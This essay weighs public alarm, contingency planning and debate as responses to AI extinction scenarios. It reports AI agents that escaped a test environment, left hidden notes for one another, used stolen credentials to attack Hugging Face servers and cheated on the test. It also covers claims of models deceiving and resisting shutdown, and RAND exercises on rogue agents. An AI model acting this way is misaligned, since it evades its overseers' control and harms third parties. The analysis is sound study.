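# How societies should respond to speculative scenarios of AI-driven extinction: public alarm, contingency planning or debate

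## What the scenarios are and the three responses to them

An AI extinction scenario is an account of how advanced artificial intelligence could lead to the death of all humans. Philosophers and computer scientists have written such accounts for more than two decades, and in 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public statement that the danger deserves attention. Nobody can measure the odds of these scenarios, and people who know the technology well disagree about whether to take them seriously at all.

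A society that doesn't ignore such a claim can respond in three ways. The first is public alarm, in which citizens become frightened and demand action. Some campaigners want this, and others merely accept it. The second is contingency planning, in which institutions decide in advance who will do what if a specified event occurs. In the third, society limits itself to research and debate until it knows more. The choice became urgent in 2026, when AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. A few weeks later, a researcher's resignation made extinction a topic of conversation at family dinners.

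### The main scenarios

Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), sorts the scenarios by whether they begin with people using very powerful AI as a weapon or losing control of it.

An engineered disease is the usual example of a weapon. Someone uses an AI system to help design a new pathogen, makes it in a laboratory and releases it in several places at once. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined this route in 2025. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, they judged that AI could transform the design of synthetic pathogens, but they still pictured humans overseeing and carrying out the attack. Little of this scenario has been observed beyond people asking AI systems for dangerous biological help. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request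 for help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, though it granted that the same research could serve vaccine development. It is an inference that an AI could supply the missing skill, that the resulting disease would work as designed, and that it would reach every person on Earth, which would be very difficult for any disease.

In the nuclear scenario, an AI system causes a nuclear war between states, and blast, fallout and "nuclear winter" kill people. The weapons already exist, but AI's role in their use is conjecture. The RAND researchers concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if armed forces build AI models into the chain of decisions that leads to a launch, or if models gain unauthorised access to that chain.

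Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it without very great losses, if at all. The reasoning starts from misalignment, a mismatch between the goal a system pursues and the goal its makers intended. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated it with a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, instructed to make as many paper clips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paper clip factories. It does this because people are in the way of its goal, not because it is hostile to them. It would also resist being switched off, because it could then make no more paper clips. Current versions of the story usually add recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build a more capable AI, which helps to build the next one, until the process runs faster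 than humans can follow.

Parts of this scenario have been observed, and the rest is inference. In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment, exchanged messages without permission and used stolen credentials. AI also already speeds up AI research. METR, an independent research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tasks as a year earlier. A column in The Business Times, *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), attributes the acceleration to the models' own help rather than to extra computing power. But nobody has observed AI improving itself in a cycle that runs without people, or a system that survives a determined effort to shut it down, let alone one with the means to kill everybody. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that the systems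 of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, but it came out in February, before the July breach. Even so, according to Axios, AI would have to get much better at many things, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

Even believers find the later steps hard to describe. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the September alarm, wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council on frontier risk at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told reporters that the arguments "don't really hold water" and that they help the laboratories recruit. Business Today reports that contributors to MIT Technology Review also disagreed. One saw no realistic route from present-day AI to the death of everyone, while another pointed out that developments once dismissed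 as speculative had since become more plausible. The vagueness weakens the case but does not refute it. The vague steps are the ones nobody has observed, and readers cannot check them without a description.

### What makes a risk speculative

A speculative risk is a danger that people infer from argument or models, with no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Aviation regulators can calculate a crash rate by dividing crashes by flights, but there is no comparable data for human extinction. Calling a risk speculative describes the kind of evidence for it and leaves open how large the danger is. Some steps in an extinction scenario may be speculative while others are not. Cyberattacks and epidemics have long records, but there is no past case of an AI causing human extinction.

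People in the field nevertheless estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and they call a person's estimate p(doom). Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton has called such figures wild guesses that express a gut feeling. The figures also refer to different outcomes, since some people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a lasting loss of human control.

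People outside AI labs also interpret the figures differently from people inside them. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 10% can be shorthand within the labs for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public hears it as if an airline's own head of safety were giving the odds of a crash. Both readings are understandable, but a government that treats the number as a measured failure rate will reason badly from it.

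Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to comparing the risk to a roll of the dice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger has no fixed probability, because its size depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei has to believe this, since nothing else would justify a company that races towards superintelligence while asking others to be careful. That reply concerns Amodei's motive and does not refute his point that forecasting a man-made danger partly means forecasting how people will react to the forecast.

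### From a one-sentence statement to the Hugging Face breach

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the signatories were overlooking the present misuse of AI in favour of hypothetical future threats, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, together with hundreds of researchers. The statement was easy to sign because it didn't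 specify how AI might cause extinction or what should be done to prevent it.

For three years the claim rested mostly on argument. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had lowered the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It had also cut the test machines off from the internet, leaving them access only to an internal store of software packages.

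That store was the weak point. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that since May, agents in training had been leaving notes for one another in the store and using it to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know what the notes meant. They rebuilt the store, which wiped the notes, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. They divided up work and searched outside services for solutions, and on 10 July one of them found login credentials left exposed online by users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents combined these with previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July,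 and the company connected it to the attack the next day. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, more than a thousand agents took part in the escape and the attack.

The agents were only trying to score well on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Most of the agents already had the answer by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected the grader to check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, and the intrusion added nothing to their scores.

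### What the breach is evidence of

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That much seems right, since logs now show agents doing each of these things, which three years earlier were steps in a story.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The breach can therefore be read as evidence of uncontrollable machines or of careless engineering, and the two readings call for different remedies. Better isolation and a security team that read its alerts would have stopped this attack, but whether they would stop more capable agents is disputed.

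The breach is much weaker evidence about extinction. Nobody died, the agents did not improve themselves, and Hugging Face's security staff detected and contained them. OpenAI found no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's post-mortem told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is less reassuring than it seems, because the misalignment scenario does not require malice. A system that causes large harm in pursuit of a trivial target is a small-scale version of the paper clip story, and the breach supports the theorists on that point alone.

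Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, went much further. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", a remark quoted by Platformer. But nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are, such as staying hidden while defenders search or turning control of computers into power over people, so the fraction has no known total to be measured against. The investigators also acknowledged that they had used one of OpenAI's models to analyse thousands of pages of transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them, which weakens the reassuring findings as much as the alarming ones.

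### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." and that neither company was acting responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure around it, not that the work was fake.

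The post drew a much stronger reaction after Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both statements and cautioned that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". GDN Online reported that Hubinger also rated the risk from existing models as low, but this qualification spread less widely than the percentage. Some newspapers attributed the 10% to Coxon, whose post gave no figure.

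Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days. A Wall Street Journal article, republished in the Hindustan Times, described people asking about AI at a Bible study in Miami and at a hockey game in New Jersey, where two parents approached a congressman. Its reporters also wrote that only a fringe of industry experts believe AI *will* cause extinction. Hubinger had said that it *could*. Both statements may be true, and much of that week's argument came from confusing them.

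Critics suspected marketing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. But Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). He still held shares in OpenAI, and in November, after some ridicule, he promised to give their value to AI safety organisations. His finances bear on his sincerity but not on whether he is right.

On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the danger now required companies to pace the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His plan started with independent evaluators inside AI companies, followed by coordination among laboratories in democratic countries and then some agreement that would include China. He did not propose halting training, but he thought an extra year or two before models reached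 critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, backed him within a day or so, and Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too.

Politicians disagreed on how to respond. Donald Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax like his impeachments. PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) reports that he told a technology conference by telephone the same day that "the robots will not be taking over". He gave competition with China as his reason and argued that the government already had ample power over AI companies. Vice President JD Vance was milder, saying that Americans should not be afraid of AI but that the administration did want to regulate it "smartly", according to Black Enterprise's *Trump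 Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A 'Sick Conspiracy'* (2026). Former vice president Kamala Harris asked for a slowdown, a federal oversight body and an international agreement, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted "cast-iron guarantees" of safety. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that China's Global Times newspaper read Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

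Warnings about AI continued through the autumn, as did AI companies' model releases and fundraising. Hinton told Channel 4 News, in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that he saw "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. In the same month Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models, listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, and Anthropic raised US$81 billion in the largest share offering ever. Amodei's second essay, also from November, set out principles for legislation. By December people were arguing about what "pacing" meant in practice, and the disagreement about extinction had changed little since September.

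### Fear, anxiety and panic

Newspapers called the September reaction a panic, a word used for several states that lead people to behave differently. A frightened person knows what the threat is and can often see a way to avoid it. An anxious person can name neither a clear threat nor a remedy. Panic is fear that overwhelms judgement, so people act in haste and may harm themselves or others.

By these definitions, the week produced little panic. Page views of the Wikipedia article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, and people questioned their representatives. Customers of a cybersecurity firm, who had assumed that hackers would not target them or would not succeed, began to prepare for a breach. They were afraid in the useful sense, but they feared hacking, which has happened, rather than extinction.

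Warnings of extinction itself seem to have produced something closer to anxiety. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, the technology reporter Emily Forlini (2026) described a friend on an arts desk who asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse. Forlini had no answer to pass on, because the researcher, Coxon, had offered no documents, proposed no law and directed his main appeal to other researchers. She argued that such a warning is more likely to create anxiety than change, but still thought it worthwhile because it might make it easier for other insiders to speak.

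### What the three responses ask of people

Public alarm requires the most from citizens, who have to believe in the danger strongly enough to be frightened and then press legislators and companies to act. Governments have to move quickly under that pressure, before the danger is proven, and experts have to say in public what they say in private, as Coxon urged his former colleagues to do.

Contingency planning requires little of citizens beyond some money and a willingness to follow instructions in an emergency. The burden falls on governments, whose officials have to name the events that would trigger a plan, such as an AI system copying itself beyond its developer's reach, and settle who may order a data centre to shut down. They also have to rehearse, often in a tabletop exercise, where they talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. Experts have to turn vague scenarios into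 triggers that officials could recognise during a real crisis, with only partial information.

People who favor limiting the response to debate and research ask citizens to be patient. Governments would fund studies and give investigators access to company records, but hold off on measures that are costly or hard to reverse. Experts would test the scenarios' inferred steps one at a time and publish their disagreements, including what evidence would change their minds.

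Any of the three responses could lead to the kind of slowdown Amodei wants. Frightened voters might force one, a contingency plan might call for one after a specified event, and researchers might recommend one to gain time for their work. People can therefore support a slowdown without spreading alarm. Similarly, Vance wanted the public to stay calm but still expected some regulation. Trump's position is not one of the three responses, because he denies that there is a danger.

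Few people favor only one response, and the three can support each other. Research can supply the triggers for a plan, and alarm can supply the money and political will that planners usually lack. But the responses also conflict. A campaigner who wants to frighten people has reason to leave out the doubts that a researcher is obliged to publish. Planners need specific events to plan for, and the September warnings contained hardly any.

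## The case for public alarm

Some philosophers have argued that a warning should frighten people even if it is too vague to plan around. They were writing about nuclear weapons and environmental ruin, but people who want the public alarmed about AI rely on similar reasoning. It includes the claim that fear is fitting, because the danger is real and grave, and the claim that fear is useful, because frightened people do things that reduce the danger. These two claims are easy to confuse.

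Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, illustrates the difference with everyday cases. A child's fear of monsters under the bed is unfitting because there are no monsters. A scuba diver in trouble has good reason to be afraid, but panic makes it harder for her to reach the surface safely. Claims that fear is fitting and claims that it is useful therefore need different evidence. Fear of AI-driven extinction is fitting only if the scenarios are plausible enough, and it should be proportionate to their plausibility. Whether the fear is useful is a psychological and political question that experiments on frightening messages can help answer. A campaigner who shows only that fear works has made a case for manipulation, because fear of an imaginary danger might work just as well.

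### Anders and the courage to be afraid

The philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner Günther Anders thought his contemporaries were not nearly frightened enough. "Have the courage to be afraid," he wrote in a 1957 essay, which Real Life's *Balance of Terrors* contrasts with the praise of positive thinking. In 1959 he taught a seminar in Berlin on the moral problems of the atomic age and left his students a list of theses to debate, which a Mexican journal has reprinted as *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (Anders, 2019).

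Anders starts from the fact that people have been able to destroy humanity since August 1945 and will keep that ability for as long as humanity exists. He then claims that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine, a gap he called the "Promethean discrepancy". Utopians ordinarily imagine more than they can build, and Anders thought the atomic age had reversed this. He thought people's feelings fall short in the same way. Someone may be able to picture one killing and regret it, but nobody can picture a hundred thousand, so it is easier to kill that many by pressing a button than to kill one person. Psychologists already used "subliminal" for a stimulus too small to produce a reaction, and Anders proposed "supraliminal" for one that is too large.

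If restraint depends on feeling, and feeling fails as the stakes rise, then people will be least restrained when the most is at stake. Anders concluded that people have a duty to enlarge their capacity for fear until it matches what they can do, and to spread that fear to others. *Welcome to the Anderscene* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2024) gives his instruction in English as "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself". He saw no reason to leave the task to political and military leaders, because he doubted that they could imagine the danger any better than the people they governed.

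Anders wanted fear that would drive people into the streets, not under the bed. It should be fear for everyone, including later generations, and people who feel it should not be afraid of those who call them cowards. Such fear would be useful, but Anders argues mainly that fear is fitting and gives little reason to expect that frightened people will feel this kind and not another.

Anders's case for alarm was stronger for the bomb than it is for AI. By 1959 atomic weapons had destroyed two cities, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence. His point that carries over best is that people lose sight of what they are doing when machines and chains of command separate them from the result. Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* extends this point from the bomber pilot to the engineer who deploys an AI model that turns against its creator. But a failure of imagination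 can only explain why people would underrate a real danger, not show that the danger is real.

### Jonas and the priority of the bad forecast

Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, offered a rule for cases in which nobody knows whether the danger is real. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, influenced the German Green movement. Jonas worried less about nuclear war than about ordinary industrial life slowly exhausting and polluting the planet, which he thought would be harder to stop.

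The first part of his argument concerns decisions:

1. Modern technology can damage or end human life far into the future.
2. Its effects reach further than anyone can predict, so forecasts will conflict.
3. Nobody may gamble with humanity's "existence or essence", in words that Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy and Faith* quotes.
4. So when forecasts conflict and everything is at stake, people should listen to those who warn of catastrophe.

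Bertrand Guillaume's *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019) discusses how far this rule amounts to the precautionary principle, the family of rules that allow or require action against a grave danger before it is proven.

The second part concerns feelings, because Jonas thought that reason can establish a duty but cannot by itself make anyone act on it. Feeling has to supply the motive, but people feel far more for those around them than for strangers who will live a century from now. Fear is the best candidate because people recognise an evil more easily, and with less disagreement, than a good. Fear of a distant evil doesn't arise unaided, so Jonas concluded that people have a duty to summon it by picturing what may happen. He called this the "heuristics of fear", from the Greek word for discovery, since people find out what they value when they imagine losing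 it. He described fear as "an extremely useful first word" in moral thinking, but did not want it to be the last word.

Ferguson defends the idea of a duty to feel something by arguing that people can partly choose what to imagine, even though they can't usually choose their feelings. A driver who once narrowly avoided a collision can recall it as she approaches the same junction, and she will probably take more care. Aristotle advised lawgivers to make distant dangers seem close so that citizens would stay on guard, while Jonas asked citizens to do this for themselves.

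An official could follow the decision rule calmly, and then the public would not need to be frightened. Jonas would reply that officials and voters won't follow the rule unless they feel something. Ferguson objects that this is a psychological claim made without empirical evidence, and that people sometimes respond to reasons without being afraid. Ferguson also asks who should be afraid, and how much. Jonas set no limits, so his demand for fear seems to include children and people with no power over the outcome.

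Jonas's argument also raises a political difficulty, because he wrote that averting ecological disaster might require a benign tyranny and even a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Critics have called him an authoritarian. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, defends him by reading those passages as examples of his own method, in which he describes tyranny to frighten readers into changing voluntarily while they still can. This defence clears Jonas of wanting a tyrant, but if he sometimes describes a prospect mainly for its effect, readers have to wonder which of his other warnings he means literally.

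### Dupuy and treating the catastrophe as certain

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built on Jonas but disagreed with most people about what prevents action. His book on "enlightened doomsaying" appeared in French in 2002 and in English in 2023 as *How to Think About Catastrophe*. Childs writes in *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'* that the book aims to make doomsaying possible again.

In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy thinks the real obstacle to preventing disasters is that "we do not believe what we know". Politicians usually blame their inaction on scientific uncertainty, which he considers mostly an alibi. He recalls that before the First World War, Henri Bergson thought war both probable and impossible. Once Germany had declared war, it seemed ordinary almost at once. A disaster becomes believable only by happening, when it is too late to prevent it. Dupuy also cites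 a finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution.

Dupuy traces people's disbelief in catastrophe to how they think about time. They picture the future as a tree of branching possibilities, and since none of the branches is real yet, none of them is frightening. He proposes that people instead regard the future as fixed, imagine themselves after the catastrophe and judge the present from there. He argues that people act only on dangers they believe in, and believe only in what they take to be real, so they should treat the catastrophe as part of the actual future in order to prevent it.

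This looks self-defeating, because if the warning succeeds there is no future catastrophe to have inspired it. Dupuy's solution is to treat the catastrophe as certain to be averted "barring an accident", which has a very small probability ε. Deterrence then works with probability 1 − ε, but only because ε is greater than zero. If ε were zero, the future would contain no catastrophe, so people would have nothing to fear and would stop taking the precautions that had kept them safe. Dupuy insists that the accident is already written into the future, and he compares the result to two superposed states in quantum mechanics.

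Most readers won't need to believe that the future is fixed. They can still look back from an imagined disaster and ask what should have been done, and keep a small chance of failure in mind so that nobody relaxes.

The argument fits AI less well than it fits global warming and the end of cheap fossil fuels, Dupuy's main subjects. He maintained that experts on those dangers already knew what was coming but kept quiet in public to avoid causing panic. Experts on AI disagree about the danger itself. In a 2023 survey that New Humanist cites, AI experts gave a median estimate of 5% that superintelligence, if achieved, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. Someone who gives that estimate and then tells the public that the catastrophe is certain is asking people to believe something he doesn't believe himself.

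### The argument applied to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares don't face that difficulty, because they do expect the worst. Their book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On their view great fear is plainly fitting, but in *Are you saying we should panic?*, on the book's website, they answer that they want government officials to take the problem seriously.

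Some people who want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence argue against panic, because prevention would take cooperation between countries and they think this calls for "level heads". They point out that societies did not survive fascism or the nuclear standoff by panicking. That is true, but many people were frightened in both periods, so the examples don't show that officials would have acted if the public had been calm.

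Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people who believe them shouldn't attack AI researchers, because violence would poison the debate and make international agreement harder to reach. The Unabomber, who killed people in the name of resisting technology, did not reverse industrialisation. They are not pacifists, however, and accept that some causes justify risking lives. New Humanist reports that Yudkowsky has suggested the United States should consider air strikes on rogue data centres if international regulation fails. Rejecting private violence while accepting force by governments is consistent, and most people hold some version of that view. But a writer who persuades the public that a few laboratories are about to kill everyone cannot ensure that every reader will respect the distinction.

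Yoshua Bengio told New Humanist that public awareness is "one of the most important factors" in managing catastrophic risk from AI. He said societies had decades to respond to climate change but may not have as long this time, since existing models already show early signs of deceiving people and acting to preserve themselves. If governments act mainly when voters push them, and time is short, voters need to hear about the danger early. Bengio's position is milder than Anders's, because people can be aware of a danger without fearing it.

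Anders and Dupuy would expect awareness alone to achieve little, and some evidence supports them. In YouGov polls, the share of Britons who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, and 39% of Americans in 2024 were concerned that AI might end the human race. Yet in late 2025 the magazine New Humanist found only a few small protests. People may not have believed what they told the pollsters, or may have thought the danger remote. They may also, as the magazine suggests, have been reluctant to oppose a technology that might cure someone they love.

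Yudkowsky and Soares mainly advise people who accept the argument on how to behave. They warn against acts of desperation, and they tell anyone who calculates that violence would do good to stop calculating consequences and follow fixed moral rules. Anders recommended company and action over solitary dread. He also told his students that they would repeatedly fail to feel as much fear as the danger deserved, and that each failure was a reason to try again. That advice may sustain an activist, but it offers less to someone like Emily Forlini's friend on the arts desk, who had no obvious action to take. This bears on Ferguson's question about who should be afraid. Fear is most likely to be useful in people who can act on it, such as legislators and the staff of AI companies, and most likely to be only a burden on everyone else.

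### The fear of going without AI

Jonas's rule gives priority to forecasts of catastrophe, but one can also forecast catastrophe for a world without advanced AI. Such a world might fail to stop an engineered pandemic or another disaster that a superintelligence could have prevented. Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, now puts more weight on what humanity would lose without it. He told New Humanist that any path to a really great future must sooner or later pass through superintelligence. Politicians who warn that China will win the AI race make a similar appeal to fear.

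Jonas has a good reply to part of this. His rule protects humanity's existence, and he thought it reckless to stake that existence on improvements, however large. Cures and longer lives are improvements. People would suffer and die without them, but humanity would survive and could build the technology later. A delay of a year or two, of the kind Dario Amodei has proposed, would do much less harm than giving up AI forever.

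The reply does not work if going without AI might also lead to extinction. Jonas's rule would then forbid both choices, because each puts humanity at stake. The only way to choose would be to judge which danger is more likely, but Jonas wrote the rule for people who could not make that judgment.

Drastic measures against AI raise a similar problem, because they may be dangerous too. New Humanist warns that frightened legislators pass rushed laws, and that "Panics fade, but laws linger." It describes a 2024 proposal for worldwide monitoring of the computing power that companies use to train advanced models. The proposal itself conceded that such a system could "entrench authoritarian regimes". Jonas's rule covers humanity's "essence" as well as its existence, and a permanent global tyranny would surely threaten that essence. Anyone who invokes the rule against AI therefore has to apply it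 to drastic methods of stopping AI too. Expiry dates and judicial review would make those methods less dangerous, although an alarmed public may regard such safeguards as a waste of time.

### Warnings that look false because they worked

A warning that prevents a disaster also removes the evidence that would have proved it right. Dupuy observed that once people prevent a catastrophe, it seems impossible again and their efforts look useless. Others call this the preparedness paradox. In Greek myth, Cassandra foretold disasters correctly but nobody believed her. An introductory note to Jonas's *The Heuristics of Fear* describes him as hoping to be a Cassandra in reverse. He wanted people to believe his prophecies and so keep them from coming true.

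It would be unfair to mock people for an alarm that prevented a disaster, but any alarmist whose disaster failed to arrive can claim to have prevented it. Telling a danger that people averted from one that never existed takes other evidence, such as near misses or places that took no precautions. In Dupuy's account of ordinary prevention, a warning describes what would happen if nobody acted, rather than what will happen, so it should be tested against cases where nobody did act. The Hugging Face breach is a small example, since it showed what OpenAI's agents would do with the usual safeguards lowered.

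No such test is possible for extinction itself. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence. If governments prevent anyone from building it, humanity's survival will neither confirm nor refute the claim, and voters will have to decide whether to keep the ban without ever learning whether they needed it.

### The cost of false alarms

People stop listening after repeated false alarms, but those who favour public alarm usually reply that the stakes justify some of them. Households put up with a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone burns the toast, because a missed fire is much worse. Extinction is worse than any fire, so on this reasoning society should tolerate a great many mistaken warnings about AI.

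Comparing public alarm to a smoke alarm leaves out that people may remove the battery after too many false alarms. Similarly, a false alarm about extinction wastes effort and may also make people ignore a later alarm that is true. Suppose there is a 1% chance that today's warning concerns an imminent danger, and that if it does, raising the alarm has a 50% chance of averting the disaster. The alarm then improves humanity's chance of survival by half a percentage point. Suppose also that a false alarm makes a later one 10 percentage points less likely to succeed, and that there is a 20% chance of needing a later one. The expected loss is then about two percentage points (0.99 × 0.10 × 0.20), four times the gain. If the chance that today's warning is right were 10%, the gain would be five points and the loss less than two, so raising the alarm would be worthwhile.

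These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the choice to raise the alarm now depends on how likely the warning is to be right and how much trust it will use up if it is wrong. The size of the catastrophe is not enough to decide, because extinction is also at stake in the later alarm.

Researchers who raise alarms depend on the same public trust. If one prominent researcher's warning doesn't come true, the public may become more sceptical of the others, including more careful ones. Each researcher bears only part of this loss of trust, so they will probably raise more alarms than is good for them as a group.

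Warnings that come with a date are more likely to leave people feeling misled. Jacob Coxon's gave the end of the decade. He said "could", so humanity's survival would not strictly prove him wrong, but many people will treat 2030 as a deadline and feel misled when it passes. Undated warnings avoid this problem, but they have to hold people's attention for much longer. Anders's warnings about nuclear weapons are almost seventy years old. The weapons still exist, and the absence of a nuclear war has not shown that he was mistaken, but few people now feel the fear he asked for.

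## The case for contingency planning

A contingency plan can prove unnecessary without losing much public trust, because most people never hear of it. Firefighters rehearse for explosions at chemical plants that never explode, and people living nearby don't trust them less for it. People who want governments to plan for AI disasters hope to avoid the loss of trust that false alarms cause in the same way. They also argue that a plan is inexpensive, that it works better than improvising, and that people can agree on one without agreeing on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

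People can support a contingency plan without agreeing on how likely the event is, which matters most when the risk is speculative. Because a plan takes effect only if the named event occurs, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million can both approve it, as long as both think the event possible and harmful. They may still disagree about how much to spend. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) write that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. The 5% is a threshold, not an estimate, and the warning system they propose would work the same way at 1%.

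Planning also helps with dangers whose timing no one controls. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) recalls that George W. Bush meant to reduce America's commitments abroad until the attacks of September 2001, and that revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave. A government may likewise have no policy on runaway AI when a crisis forces it to act.

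Much of a contingency plan would be useful even if AI never threatened human survival. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) builds on Charles Perrow's argument that failures in complex, tightly linked systems combine in unforeseeable ways, making some accidents inevitable however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to add to such accidents. He sees many possible futures between abundance and extinction, with incidents that cost anything from millions to billions of dollars. Measures such as backup generators for hospitals would be useful in nearly all of these futures.

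Outsiders can also check whether a plan exists by asking an AI company how it would shut down a model that resisted, whereas they cannot test in 2026 whether Jacob Coxon is right about the end of the decade. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* cites a finding by Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that studies safety practices, that few of the top AI laboratories had published such a plan, though some may have unpublished ones.

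Planning documents and rehearsals are cheap, but people who rehearse an AI disaster soon ask for spare power supplies and a second communications network, which cost much more.

### The "Robot Insurgency" exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional crisis that RAND put to four groups over two months beginning in spring 2025. Players took the roles of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each exercise took two hours and required no preparation.

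The first turn opens after a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

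Nearly everything the players wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess would have been very damaging. The players asked for faster ways to trace an attack by AI. They also looked for "no-regret" steps that would be useful no matter who was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and hardening military communications.

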